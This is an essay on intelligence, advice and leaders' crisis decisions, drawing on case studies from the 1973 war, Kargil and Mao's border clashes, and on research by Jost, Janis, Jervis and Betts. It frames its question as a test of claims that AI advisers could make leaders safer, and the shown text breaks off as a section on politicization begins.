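# Whether better intelligence and advice have made leaders decide more safely

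## What counts as better information and a safer decision

Governments pay spies, eavesdroppers and analysts to identify dangers, and leaders keep advisers to help them decide how to respond. The usual argument for this spending is that better-informed leaders make better decisions and, above all, enter fewer wars by mistake. Two warnings from 2024 show why many people believe this and why others doubt it. In August, the CIA and other American agencies gave Austria information about a plan, inspired by Islamic State, to attack a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna. Austrian police made arrests, and the attack did not happen. The CIA's deputy director, David Cohen, called the plot "quite advanced", CNN (2024) reported. In March, American officials had warned Russia that extremists were about to attack a large gathering in Moscow. President Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as provocation,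 Voice of America reported in *US Invoked 'Duty to Warn' Ahead of Moscow Attacks* (2024). Three days later, gunmen attacked a concert hall on the edge of the city.

The Austrian and Russian cases are not fully comparable. The warning to Moscow named the right hall but suggested an attack within days, according to MCAC's *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*, a bulletin from a Maryland state intelligence centre. The American embassy's public notice of 7 March covered the next two days. The gunmen attacked on 22 March and killed 144 people. Austria's warning also came from a friend, whereas Russia's came from an adversary it suspected of trying to unsettle the country. The United States has discounted a rival's warning too. In 2011, according to VOA, Russia's security service told American officials that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a US resident, was an adherent of extremist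 groups. The Americans concluded that he posed no domestic threat, and in 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon.

When a warning fails, the fault may lie in the warning, the person who receives it, or the relationship between the two sides, and scholars disagree about which is usual. After a disaster, people often say that leaders ignored good warnings. Christoph Meyer, who wrote *Warning about War* with Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, came to doubt this. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), he asked whether such accounts exaggerate the quality of the warnings and understate how hard it is to know whom to believe. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* is more pessimistic about governments, arguing that even robust systems for spotting conflict early rarely lead to timely political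 action. Judging whether better intelligence and advice have made leaders decide more safely first requires careful definitions of "better" and "more safely".

### How intelligence reaches a leader

Agencies first collect intelligence by intercepting messages, photographing bases from satellites and recruiting informants. Analysts then weigh the material, discard what they think is false, and write down what they believe is going on. Finally, leaders receive a briefing, on paper or in person. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes how the officer who presents the President's Daily Brief, the US president's regular intelligence summary, also listens for questions and reactions and carries them back to the agencies. A leader's curiosity or boredom therefore affects what the analysts do next.

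Intelligence can be collected and analyzed but still not reach decision makers. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Israeli journalist Ben Caspit partly blamed a database that required decision makers to retrieve reports themselves, whereas the intelligence services had previously sent reports to them.

Analysts produce intelligence estimates, which are written judgements about what is happening or likely to happen. In the United States the most formal kind is the National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE. Advice is a recommendation about what to do. "Egypt will probably not attack this year" is an estimate, and "leave the reserves at home" is advice. A leader may accept that estimate but reject the advice and call up the reserves as insurance. Estimates and advice usually come from different people. Ministers, generals, national security advisers and old friends give advice. American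 analysts, as Riehle explains, may try to persuade a reader of their conclusion about the facts but do not tell the reader what to do.

Information and advice can be hard to separate. CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), a guide to fifty years of writing on the subject, calls the line between analysis and advocacy "hazy and subjective". It traces the argument back to 1949, when Sherman Kent, who later ran the office that wrote the NIEs, wanted analysts to keep some distance from policy, and Willmoore Kendall thought that distance would make them useless. For example, an NIE of October 1990 forecast that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within a year, and added that the United States and its European allies could do little to preserve the country's unity. That last judgement is an estimate in form, but a busy official could easily read it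 as a recommendation to stay out.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Some estimates serve as warnings. Strategic warning is notice that an adversary may attack or that a danger is growing, without the time, place or method. Tactical warning is notice of a particular attack, specific enough to act on. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, describes the purpose of strategic warning as making officials reconsider how well prepared they are. If analysts wait for hard evidence, a strategic warning comes too late to be useful, but if they warn without it, officials may not believe them and may later accuse them of raising false alarms.

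Both strategic and tactical warning preceded Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, recounts that American and British intelligence services gave their governments strategic warning three months ahead. Russian forces then massed near the border, a stage that military planners sometimes call operational warning. Tactical warning came on 19 February, days before the first bombardment, when field hospitals appeared near the border.

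Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found so little agreement among American intelligence officers and scholars about what "warning" means that he wants the terms "strategic warning" and "tactical warning" phased out. The distinction still matters in practice, because a leader can respond to strategic warning only with general measures, such as putting more troops on alert, building up stockpiles or making a diplomatic approach, whereas tactical warning permits an arrest or an interception. Sources disagree about which does more for safety. A working group on intelligence reform, quoted by Davis, argued in 1996 that a country is better off prepared for a general threat, even if the specific attack surprises it, than expecting the attack without being prepared. Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, compared failures with successes and concluded that success depends on both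 precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to listen. But Dahl's cases are surprise attacks, where the task is to stop one attack. In a slowly worsening rivalry, there may be no single attack to detect, and strategic warning may be all that a leader gets.

### Five steps from information to outcome

For information to make a decision safer, five things must all hold:

1. Accurate information about the danger exists, in the hands of an intelligence service or an adviser.
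2. It reaches the leader in time.
3. The leader believes it.
4. It changes what the leader chooses.
5. The changed choice lowers the danger once adversaries have responded.

Thomas Mahnken, whose work Copple draws on, divides the same process into four steps: an intelligence service collects or misses signs of an enemy's act, analysts read the signs rightly or wrongly, decision makers act or do not, and their action is correct or incorrect. The list above also separates hearing a report from believing it, and continues past the decision to the adversary's reply.

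Ukraine shows why both additions are needed. According to Copple, France and Germany were caught off guard because they refused to believe that Putin was serious. The United States believed its intelligence services and changed its conduct by declassifying Russia's plans, in order to rally allies and press Moscow to call off the attack. The disclosures may well have left Ukraine's friends better prepared, but they did not prevent the war.

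A chain of fairly reliable steps can be weak as a whole. Suppose, with invented figures, that each step holds in 80 per cent of the cases in which the steps before it held. The probability that all five hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about one case in three. Spending on collection alone would help less than one might expect: make the first step certain, leave the others as they are, and the figure rises only to 0.8⁴, about 0.41. If leaders believed unwelcome findings only one time in five, with the other steps still at 0.8, the chain would hold in about 8 cases out of 100, and perfect collection would raise that to 10.

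In practice the steps are not independent, so multiplying their five success rates does not reliably give the success rate of the whole chain. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the chain would succeed about 33 per cent of the time under independence, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent. It would be 80 per cent if all the failures fell in the same fifth of cases. Failures can coincide in this way when a leader plainly dislikes a certain finding, because analysts may stop looking for it and briefers may stop raising it. The figure would be 0 if each step failed in a different fifth of cases. Failures can spread out like this when success at one step makes another harder. Precise information tends to arrive late, with little time left to act on it, and the warnings that would change a decision most are the ones that contradict what the leader already thinks.

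Failure at the fifth step, when a leader changes a choice and the new one misfires, can also leave everyone worse off than ignorance would have. When another step fails, because a report never arrives or the leader disregards it, the leader mostly does what he or she would have done without it. In the invented figures, the leader changes the choice in 41 cases out of 100, which lowers the danger in 33 and does not in 8. If each of those 8 raised the danger by four times as much as each of the 33 lowered it, the harm would cancel almost all of the benefit.

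### Safer, as opposed to cautious, accurate or successful

A safer decision is one that lowers the chance of catastrophe, judged by what the leader could have known at the time. That includes what the leader would have learned from a briefing they refused, but not facts that surfaced ten years later.

A successful decision can still be unsafe. If a leader runs a one-in-ten risk of nuclear war to win a border province, the decision is reckless even if it succeeds. Accuracy is a property of beliefs, and an accurate belief can lead to a dangerous act. For example, a correct estimate that a neighbour's army is weak may persuade a leader to invade.

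A cautious decision can be unsafe, although caution is easily mistaken for safety. Israel made such a decision in October 1973. Its planners counted on 48 hours of clear warning before any Egyptian attack. Egypt, as Copple recounts, had held exercises near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s, until a surge of troops there looked ordinary. That autumn it called up reservists for the exercise, then let it be known that 20,000 of them had been sent home. The evidence was mixed, and Israel held off mobilizing, which was the more restrained and cheaper course. It ordered a partial call-up only on the morning of 6 October, the day of the attack, although its own plans required one at least two days before a war.

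A needless call-up wastes money and some credibility. But suppose that meeting an attack unready would do fifty times as much harm, and that a timely call-up would prevent that harm. Mobilizing is then a better bet than waiting for certainty whenever the chance of war exceeds one in fifty. This calculation leaves out the other side's reaction, and the conclusion would be reversed if mobilizing frightened a neighbour into striking first. Neither the more active course nor the quieter one is always safer.

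### Intelligence failure and policy failure

An intelligence failure is a wrong or missing judgement by the intelligence service. A policy failure is a bad decision by the leader, whatever the quality of the intelligence. One episode can involve both. In 1973, Israel's military intelligence watched the Egyptian air force for signs of war and misread what the ground forces were doing, which was certainly an intelligence failure. But staking the country's defence on two days of clear notice was a decision, and it would have been questionable even with better analysts.

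The case of the 1990 Yugoslav estimate involved, at most, a policy failure. The estimate's forecast came true, but Riehle reports that it had little effect on American decisions. Washington was preoccupied with the Soviet Union, and two of the senior officials who received the estimate considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and disliked its conclusions. Whether their inaction was a policy failure depends on whether anything would have helped, which was doubtful according to the estimate itself.

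Politicians have an interest in blurring the distinction between poor intelligence and poor decisions. Riehle quotes Thomas Fingar, a former senior American analyst, as saying that Washington recognizes only two outcomes, "policy success and intelligence failure". Intelligence services can also overrate their own work. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for ministers, reviewed 36 of its own papers on communist intentions and judged only three of them wrong. The committee acknowledged in the review that it had also failed to foresee the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the North Korean invasion of 1950, which the count missed because it covered only written judgements.

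Intelligence agencies can fail to foresee an event without anyone being negligent. When Congress complained that the agencies had not foreseen the 1974 coup in Portugal, Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, replied, "Why the hell should we know better than the government that's being overthrown?" (*The Limits of Intelligence*, The Wilson Quarterly, 2010).

A warning can also look wrong because it prevented an attack. Martin Herem, who took command of Estonia's defence forces in 2018, reportedly told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job description. If the service raises the alarm, the army mobilizes and the enemy decides not to attack, critics will say there was never any threat. The Vienna warning avoided this criticism because the police had a suspect to put on trial, whereas a government that decides against war leaves no such proof of the threat. The suspect received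 a 15-year sentence in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Would-be Taylor Swift concert attacker loses privacy case against Disney* (2026).

### Three positions

Some writers on AI argue that it could improve safety because better information leads to safer choices. They suggest that leaders with capable AI advisers would see dangers sooner and misjudge their rivals less often. The closest thing to a test of that premise is the history of how leaders have used intelligence and advice from people, although AI advisers may differ from spies and ministers in ways that change the result.

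Three positions compete to explain that history. The most hopeful is that good information and advice prevent disasters, so the main task is to obtain them and get them to the leader in time. A more sceptical position is that motives and politics determine whether leaders neglect information, politicize it, or fall into an excessive harmony with their analysts, where neither side challenges the other. The most uncomfortable is that better information can make leaders bolder by showing them where an opponent is weak and how much they might get away with.

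## The case that good information and advice prevent disasters

People who believe that good information and advice prevent disasters argue that when a leader blunders, someone in the same government often knew better, and that the leader would have chosen differently if he had received that knowledge and weighed it properly. Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, makes the fullest recent case, and gives four examples in the *Introduction* to *Bureaucracies at War* (Jost 2024). When India set up outposts in 1961 on land that China also claimed, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru's defence advisers feared that Chinese deployments made the posts impossible to hold. American war games forecast that bombing would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. In 1969, Chinese diplomats quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was as severe as Mao Zedong believed.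 In 1999, Pakistani diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to tolerate an incursion into Indian-held Kashmir. All four governments went ahead and failed to get what they wanted.

Jost finds that states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the international crises they have started since the Second World War. Some of those failures were bad luck, since no government can be sure how an adversary will react. But some governments miscalculate more than others, meaning that they start or escalate a conflict based on a mistaken view of the likely losses or outcome. If the difference comes from how they gather and weigh information, better ways of doing so should prevent some disasters. Researchers have looked for that link in how small groups of advisers reach decisions and in the rules that connect a leader to the rest of the government.

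### Scoring how presidents decided

The psychologist Irving Janis made the word "groupthink" famous. It describes what happens when a close-knit group values agreement so highly that its members stop examining the choice in front of them. His early evidence came from case histories. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tried to put the idea to a statistical test. They scored American presidents' handling of 19 crises for seven symptoms of defective decision making, which Janis and Leon Mann had listed ten years earlier:

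- The group considers too few options.
- It overlooks some of the aims at stake.
- It does not examine the risks of the option it prefers.
- It searches poorly for information.
- It favours the information that suits it.
- It never returns to options that it rejected early.
- It makes no detailed plans for carrying out the decision, or for what to do if things go wrong.

A group with few of these symptoms has high process quality. Outside experts then rated how each crisis had affected vital American interests and the level of international conflict. Decisions with more symptoms tended to have worse outcomes for American interests and were more likely to increase international conflict.

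Nineteen cases can show the direction of such a link much better than its strength. In a sample of that size, chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.46 or stronger, positive or negative, one time in twenty (correlations run from −1 to 1). If the observed correlation were 0.46, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.75. At the low end, a president who improved his procedures would gain almost nothing.

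Welch (1989) soon challenged the scores in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*. He compared the study's treatment of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the best documented of the 19 cases, with newer evidence. He concluded that the study had relied on incomplete sources, and he questioned both its conclusions and its criteria for a good decision process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

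Rescoring one of the 19 cases would probably not eliminate a strong correlation. But if new evidence can change historians' account of the crisis they know best, the scores for the other 18 are less reliable than they seem. Complete archives would not settle Welch's separate doubt about the criteria. A president with an hour to decide may have good reason not to reopen an option he has already rejected, yet this counts as a defect on a checklist.

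In *Antecedents of groupthink*, Schafer and Crichlow (1996) re-examined the same 19 crises to find what leads to the symptoms of groupthink. They identified five conditions: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedure, a group's inflated view of itself, closed-mindedness, and pressure to agree. Two other conditions that Janis had expected to matter, a recent failure and similarity among members, were not associated with faulty decisions. A leader can at least try to change the five conditions. But because the study reused the old cases, it could not independently confirm that good process is associated with good outcomes.

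*Decision Making during International Crises* covered crises from 1945 to 1975. In a later study, *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They coded each decision from case histories and asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the results for national interests and for the level of conflict. They then used regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome when the others are held constant. Stress, shortage of time and other features of the situation made very little difference to the outcome or to how well the group handled information. The group's structure and its handling of information were each significantly related to both ratings.

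This is better evidence for the hopeful position than the 1987 study, because a president can decide who attends meetings and whether anyone has to defend the figures, even though he can't make a crisis slow and calm. Schafer and Crichlow later enlarged their set to 39 cases for a 2010 book, *Groupthink versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*. Having more cases reduces the role of luck in the result, but it doesn't correct errors shared by all the histories that researchers use to score the cases.

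### Rules that carry information to the leader

A small group of advisers can argue well and still lack a fact known only in another ministry, so Jost (2018), in the doctoral dissertation *Decision by Design*, studies the whole route by which information passes from officials to the leader. Jost describes two schools of thought. One holds that military, diplomatic and intelligence officials pursue their own preferences, which makes decisions worse and violence more likely. The other holds that leaders have the tools to manage those officials. Henry Kissinger took the first view in his memoirs, where he complained that a large bureaucracy "confuses wise policy with smooth administration". Jost argues that bureaucracy helps under some rules and harms under others.

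He calls these rules national security institutions. They determine which agencies have access to the leader, how candidly officials can speak, and whether agencies see one another's information. It matters most that information can travel up from officials to the leader and sideways between agencies. An integrated system allows both, while each of the other main designs allows only one.

| Design | How information moves | Typical route to miscalculation | Example |
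|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Agencies reach the leader and can check one another | Fewest errors, because rivals fill gaps and challenge weak claims | India during its 2001–2002 crisis with Pakistan |
| Siloed | Each agency reports upward, with little sharing between them | The leader trusts a report that nobody else has tested | Pakistan in 1999 |
| Fragmented | The leader decides at a distance from the agencies | The leader never hears what officials know | China in 1969 |

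Jost has a fourth type, which he calls dictatorial, but it is so rare that he spends little time on it.

Sharing information between agencies matters because more reports are not necessarily better reports. An intelligence officer who can see the foreign ministry's cables knows which of his own facts would be new to the leader, and a diplomat who can see the army's claims can dispute them. Diplomats have a better idea of how firmly an adversary will stand, while defence officials know more about what would happen in a fight. Diplomats' training also inclines them towards compromise and defence officials' training towards thinking about force, so they are likely to contest each other's arguments. Jost would therefore expect little benefit from doubling the number of advisers if they all came from one ministry.

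Fragmented systems do further damage over time. Officials who cannot influence a decision have little reason to build up expertise for it. In the ChinaTalk interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost says they instead try to find out what the boss thinks and look for facts that confirm it. If they can do neither, they write a report so bland that it will be safe whatever happens. A perfectly rational leader would discount such reports and be no worse off than if he had decided alone. Jost doubts that many leaders do this, because people like to hear that they were right.

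To test the theory, Jost recorded the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. States with integrated institutions were less likely than the others to start international crises in which they failed to achieve their core objectives. The difference was statistically significant, which means it is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could be large or small. Jost also found that nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another, most of them years after taking office. This is evidence against the idea that the institutions merely reflect a leader's personality, since the personality presumably did not change.

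Some democracies have had siloed or fragmented systems, and some dictatorships have had integrated ones. A prime minister who will lose office over a failed war has a strong reason to avoid one, but he may still not know which wars will fail. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of Jost's book, considers the most valuable part of the statistical work to be its finding that the design of institutions predicts how states fare in crises better than regime type does.

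### Kargil, 1999

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces crossed the line dividing Kashmir and tried to seize heights near Kargil on the Indian side. According to Jost, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif believed the move would not provoke a strong diplomatic response. It did, and Pakistan withdrew.

In Pakistan, a cabinet committee gave diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers a regular way to speak to Prime Minister Sharif. Below that level, they had few ways to share information with one another, so the army could bring Sharif a plan before anyone else in the government had tested its assumptions. Jost's chapter *Pakistan* (2024) traces the decision to go to war to the poor information this system produced. It also compares the two countries' records over time and finds that Pakistan's siloed and fragmented systems tended to do worse than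 India's integrated one.

The secrecy around the operation fits this account. According to The Wire's *The Heights of Folly*, the planners kept the operation secret from the air force, the navy and even the military's own intelligence agencies. Any of these might have asked awkward questions, for instance about air cover.

Other details fit less well. Dawn's *The making of the Kargil disaster* describes a briefing at which Sharif met the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the other planners, along with the foreign minister, the foreign secretary and the head of Pakistan's main intelligence service. That meeting, at least, was close to what an integrated system is supposed to provide. Dawn calls it his first encounter with the planners, and The Wire notes the long speculation about how much he knew of the operation and when. If the generals presented him with something already under way, Kargil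 was the army's decision more than his, and better rules for sharing information would have helped only if the army had felt bound to follow them.

### Why leaders choose worse advice

Jost argues that some leaders do without integrated institutions, despite their apparent benefits, because well-informed officials are dangerous to the person they inform. They can leak, oppose the leader in public debate or, in some countries, remove him by force. A leader who does not fear his officials can adopt an integrated system. If a leader does fear them and his survival depends on domestic matters, foreign policy advice is of little use to him, so he shuts them out, which produces a fragmented system. If he also faces serious threats from abroad, he needs some of what they know, so he hears them separately and accepts a siloed system.

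In Pakistan, fear of the army and other agencies kept every leader from building an integrated system. Civilian prime ministers tended towards silos, while military rulers, who had large plans for reshaping the economy and society, tended towards fragmentation. In India, Nehru inherited British-style institutions and redesigned them to protect his domestic agenda and keep control of the security agencies. Lyndon Johnson, who feared leaks and cared most about his domestic programme, moved discussion of the Vietnam War into small weekly lunches.

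Jost's statistics also support this part of the argument, since the design of advisory systems changes systematically with the leader's political circumstances. This is discouraging for reformers, because showing Nehru or Johnson that a wider circle of advisers would produce better information might not have persuaded either of them. Each had given up some of that information to protect himself. The view that good advice prevents disasters explains why the advice would have helped, but it needs an account of leaders' motives to explain why they arranged not to hear it.

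### Was the knowledge really there?

Mastro finds Jost's argument convincing overall, but her main objection is that he assumes officials have clear information. His case studies aim to show that leaders could have avoided a miscalculation by using information their officials already held. Mastro argues that this information is usually incomplete, and that agencies and the individuals within them interpret it differently. Officials, like leaders, lack knowledge about a war's costs and outcome. She cites the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who contends that too many variables affect war for any leader or bureaucracy to take proper account of them.

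Nehru's defence advisers feared that India's outposts were untenable, and China's victory in 1962 proved them right. But one correct warning doesn't show that leaders should heed such advisers, because somebody in any large government is likely to doubt any bold plan, including the plans that succeed. One also needs to know how often the doubters are wrong. If defence advisers objected to nine ventures in ten, a prime minister who heeded them would have avoided the disaster of 1962 but also given up most of the ventures that worked. Jost's statistics help because they compare whole systems rather than single warnings, and systems that let doubters speak did better on average.

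Mastro also points out that a leader with accurate information and well-run agencies may still misread what he is told, because people tend to fit new facts to what they already believe. Integrated institutions also require meetings, circulation of papers and argument, and a crisis leaves little time for these. She finds it unclear which kinds of bureaucracy can assemble information fastest, or how much of it a leader needs before he acts. China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam supports the concern about time. In the ChinaTalk interview, Jost says that Deng Xiaoping did learn that his army was in poor condition, mostly through informal channels, but only in about January, the month before the attack. By then he had committed himself and would have found it hard to back down.

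### What else could explain the link

Researchers who score a decision process usually know how the decision turned out, and so did the historians they rely on. After a fiasco, historians search the files for ignored memos and options that nobody discussed, which they have less reason to do after a success. The separate panels of experts who rated the outcomes in these studies are a real safeguard, because they were not simply confirming their own scores for the process, but they cannot remove a bias already in the histories.

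That bias would not have to be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that process quality has no effect at all. Every crisis has three symptoms on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and about half of the crises end badly. If historians uncover an extra 1.5 symptoms in each bad one, the average gap between failures and successes equals one standard deviation, and the correlation between recorded symptoms and bad outcomes is

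1 ÷ √(1² + 4) ≈ 0.45.

This is almost exactly the smallest size that would start to look convincing in a sample of 19 crises. Jost's measure is less vulnerable to the problem because a researcher can often find out who sat on a committee without reading about how the war went.

Hard cases could create the same false impression. When every option is bad, advisers may stop looking for alternatives and stick to the least bad one, and the crisis will probably end badly whatever they do. The difficulty of the problem would then have caused both the poor process and the bad result. Schafer and Crichlow's finding that stress and time pressure hardly mattered only partly answers this objection, because a problem can lack good options even when leaders have plenty of time.

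One way to deal with hard cases is to compare the same leader under different institutions, as Jost does with Mao. In the spring of 1962, Mao learned that Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan, might try to invade the mainland. China's system was still fairly integrated. Soldiers and diplomats discussed the danger with some candour, and the foreign ministry suspected that Chiang was acting without American support. Chinese diplomats asked the Americans through a channel in Warsaw and received a reassuring message, which President Kennedy had personally approved. China mobilized openly, but Mao did not attack. By 1969 he had wrecked the links between himself and his foreign policy officials. That March he had Soviet troops ambushed on the border, expecting a show of force to make the Soviet Union back off. Moscow escalated instead, and by the autumn it was making veiled nuclear threats. Jost finds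 no sign in the Soviet records that it had been planning military action before the ambush, so Mao seems to have created the danger he feared.

Mao's personality cannot easily explain this sharp contrast, but the situations also differed. In 1962 the economy was in ruins after the Great Leap Forward, which gave Mao a strong reason to be careful, and his opponent was restrainable by an ally. In 1969 Mao faced a superpower that had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before.

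Jost's statistical result has another possible explanation, which follows from his own theory that leaders choose poor institutions when they feel insecure at home. Insecure leaders may also start ill-judged conflicts for reasons unrelated to information, such as a need to look strong. If so, insecurity would cause both the bad institutions and the failed crises, and fixing the institutions alone would help less than it would if they were the only cause. Alliances could also explain part of the result. Mastro notes that American allies in Jost's data are more likely to have integrated institutions, and a state backed by the United States might get its way more often regardless of how it takes advice.

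### Whether the leader won, and whether anyone was safer

Jost counts a crisis as a failure when the state that began it did not achieve its main objectives. This is a reasonable measure of miscalculation but a poor measure of safety, because bullying a weak neighbour counts as a success if it works. The 1962 border war was a failure for India, but China's leaders remembered it as a successful show of force. Deng had this precedent foremost in mind when he decided to "teach a lesson" to Vietnam in 1979. China's success thus helped bring on another war, in which its army advanced slowly and suffered heavy casualties.

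The studies of presidents come closer to measuring safety, since their experts also rated whether each decision had increased international conflict. Keller, Yang and James (2022), in *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, studied violence directly. They coded how presidents made decisions in all the American cases in the International Crisis Behavior data, a large dataset of crises. After accounting for the balance of power and the setting of the conflict, they found that the structure of the advisory system, the leader's traits and the political context all affected how severe American violence was and how central it was to the response. Advice therefore seems to affect the use of force as well as the chance of winning, though so do factors that better information would not change.

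All these measures record what happened, but the safety of a decision depends on what might have happened. Jost argues in the ChinaTalk interview that we should judge decision making by its pattern over time, because a bet with a 5 per cent chance of success may succeed once, but a leader who keeps making it will eventually lose. This approach works for ordinary failures, which are common, but works badly for the worst disasters. If each of 31 crises carried a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of no nuclear war in any of them would be 0.99³¹, or about 73 per cent. Even if a way of making decisions raised the risk tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent a crisis, a sample of that size would most likely not reveal it. In these studies, careful process is associated with fewer failed ventures and less conflict, but its effect on the rarest catastrophes has to be inferred from its effect on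 smaller ones.

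## The case that motives and politics decide what leaders do with information

Some of the leaders in Jost's study chose to know less because they feared their own officials. Scholars who put motives and politics first think this reluctance is common and has many causes besides fear. They argue that leaders decide large questions mostly on the basis of their view of how the world works, their own interests and their need for political support. Leaders then use intelligence to defend the decision, or do not use it at all. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, quotes Thomas Hughes, a former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, who said that policymakers use intelligence as a drunk uses a lamp post, "for support rather than illumination".

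### How far intelligence drives large decisions

In *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy*, Pillar (2011) calls it a myth that intelligence drives major national security decisions. Paul Pillar, who spent 28 years at the CIA, divides the influences on a decision into two groups in a Yale Journal of International Affairs interview that has the same title as his book. The first group forms the leader's picture of events abroad. Intelligence contributes to that picture, but Pillar thinks gut feeling, ideas about how great powers behave and national culture have usually contributed more to decisions about going to war or reorienting grand strategy. The second group includes resources, conflicting aims and support at home. He thinks leaders are right to weigh these, and that no analyst can tell them which of two aims matters more. A decision that departs from an intelligence estimate is therefore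 not necessarily a bad one.

Analysts also repeat work that leaders do for themselves. A president who has met a foreign ruler and talked to the ambassador already has his own assessment before the official one arrives. If the two agree, the official one adds little, and if they disagree, the president will probably prefer his own. Moving analysts closer to the president may not help. Stephen Marrin, an intelligence scholar whose work Rovner discusses, restates the old dispute between Kent and Kendall as a testable claim that closeness makes analysis more useful but may also distort it.

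*In Defense of Irrelevance*, a review of Pillar's book by his former colleague George, points to an exception that Pillar himself allows. Pillar credits intelligence with a significant role in guiding American policy on terrorism and al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. Al-Qaeda was a new danger, and few politicians had fixed ideas about it. Pillar's general claim is more convincing for questions on which leaders already hold strong views.

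### Why leaders and analysts clash

Leaders need confidence and political support, and honest analysis often reduces both. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) attributes this conflict to the different jobs of leaders and analysts. To win support, a leader has to present a policy as better than the alternatives in every respect. Leaders also find it easier to live with a decision if they believe this themselves.

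Jervis's example is the Cold War debate over a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. People who feared the health effects of fallout also argued that a ban would improve American security and that inspectors could verify it. People who thought a ban would weaken the United States came to believe that testing was harmless. Yet whether fallout was dangerous had no bearing on whether a ban would improve security or could be verified. Analysts didn't have to make the decision or win support for it, so they could report that verification would be difficult. This displeased both the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations, which wanted a ban.

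The conflict gets worse once a policy is under way. Leaders avoid preparing a fallback plan, partly because news of one would weaken support for the first. When Bill Clinton began bombing Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, he had no second plan because his officials expected Slobodan Milosevic to give in at once. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, demanded that the CIA stop estimating bomb damage after its figures were well below the air force's. He objected that the low figures hurt his troops' confidence, which is a separate matter from their accuracy.

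Jervis has some sympathy for the leaders. In 1940, Winston Churchill persuaded his cabinet to reject peace talks by arguing that bombing and guerrilla warfare could break an overstretched German economy. Jervis calls this "a complete fantasy". A sound estimate of the German economy would have weakened Churchill's case for a decision that most people are now glad he made. People can still debate whether the decision was safe given what he could have known, but it is not obvious that accurate information would have improved it.

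Leaders may also have good reason to distrust analysts whose general outlook differs from theirs. In 1962 the CIA's director, John McCone, expected the Soviet Union to put missiles in Cuba, and his analysts did not. They all had the same evidence, so Jervis attributes the difference to McCone's belief that the nuclear balance shaped world politics. When conclusions depend so much on such beliefs, a president who follows his own is not simply ignoring the facts.

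### Why reorganization cannot solve it

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and reforms meant to prevent failure wither. He attributes the major failures mainly to leaders' psychology and less to analysts overlooking relevant data. Leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He also holds that intelligence failure and policy failure, though they can be defined separately, are inseparable in practice, because analysis and decision go on together and influence each other. A leader's known opinions affect which questions analysts ask, for example, so a single mistake may be a failure of both.

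He repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. The man reputedly said that he had been wrong only twice. He was right about 96 per cent of the time but missed both world wars. A colleague who forecast war every year would have predicted both wars, but ministers would probably have stopped listening to him before 1914.

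The usual remedies include worst-case analysis, appointing a devil's advocate, merging agencies, and having officials with opposing views argue in front of the leader. Betts thinks leaders lack the time for some of these and that others create new problems. For example, if all sides in a debate had equal skill and resources, the wrong arguments would become more persuasive along with the right ones, and a leader without expertise would still have to choose between experts. This objection applies to the integrated systems Jost favours, although Jost's statistics suggest that such debate helps on average.

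Lessons from one failure can also cause the next. Before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, officials disregarded raw signs of attack because finished analysis made war seem unlikely. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision makers made mostly the opposite error, relying too much on the latest raw reports and too little on finished analysis. A rule that corrected either mistake would have encouraged the other. After the 1973 war, reformers in Israel proposed new offices that closely resembled ones the United States already had, even though the American agencies had also failed to foresee the war.

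Critics call this the "no-fault" school because it seems to excuse the agencies. Rovner cites Eliot Cohen and Ariel Levite, who argue that more aggressive collection, better methods and organizational changes can produce more accurate warnings. If they are right, some leaders ignore intelligence because it is late or irrelevant. Betts and his critics can both be partly right, since a reform that cut major failures from ten a decade to six would be well worth making even though failures would continue.

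### Neglect, excessive harmony and politicization

Rovner regards some friction between leaders and analysts as normal and even useful. He identifies three ways in which the relationship breaks down.

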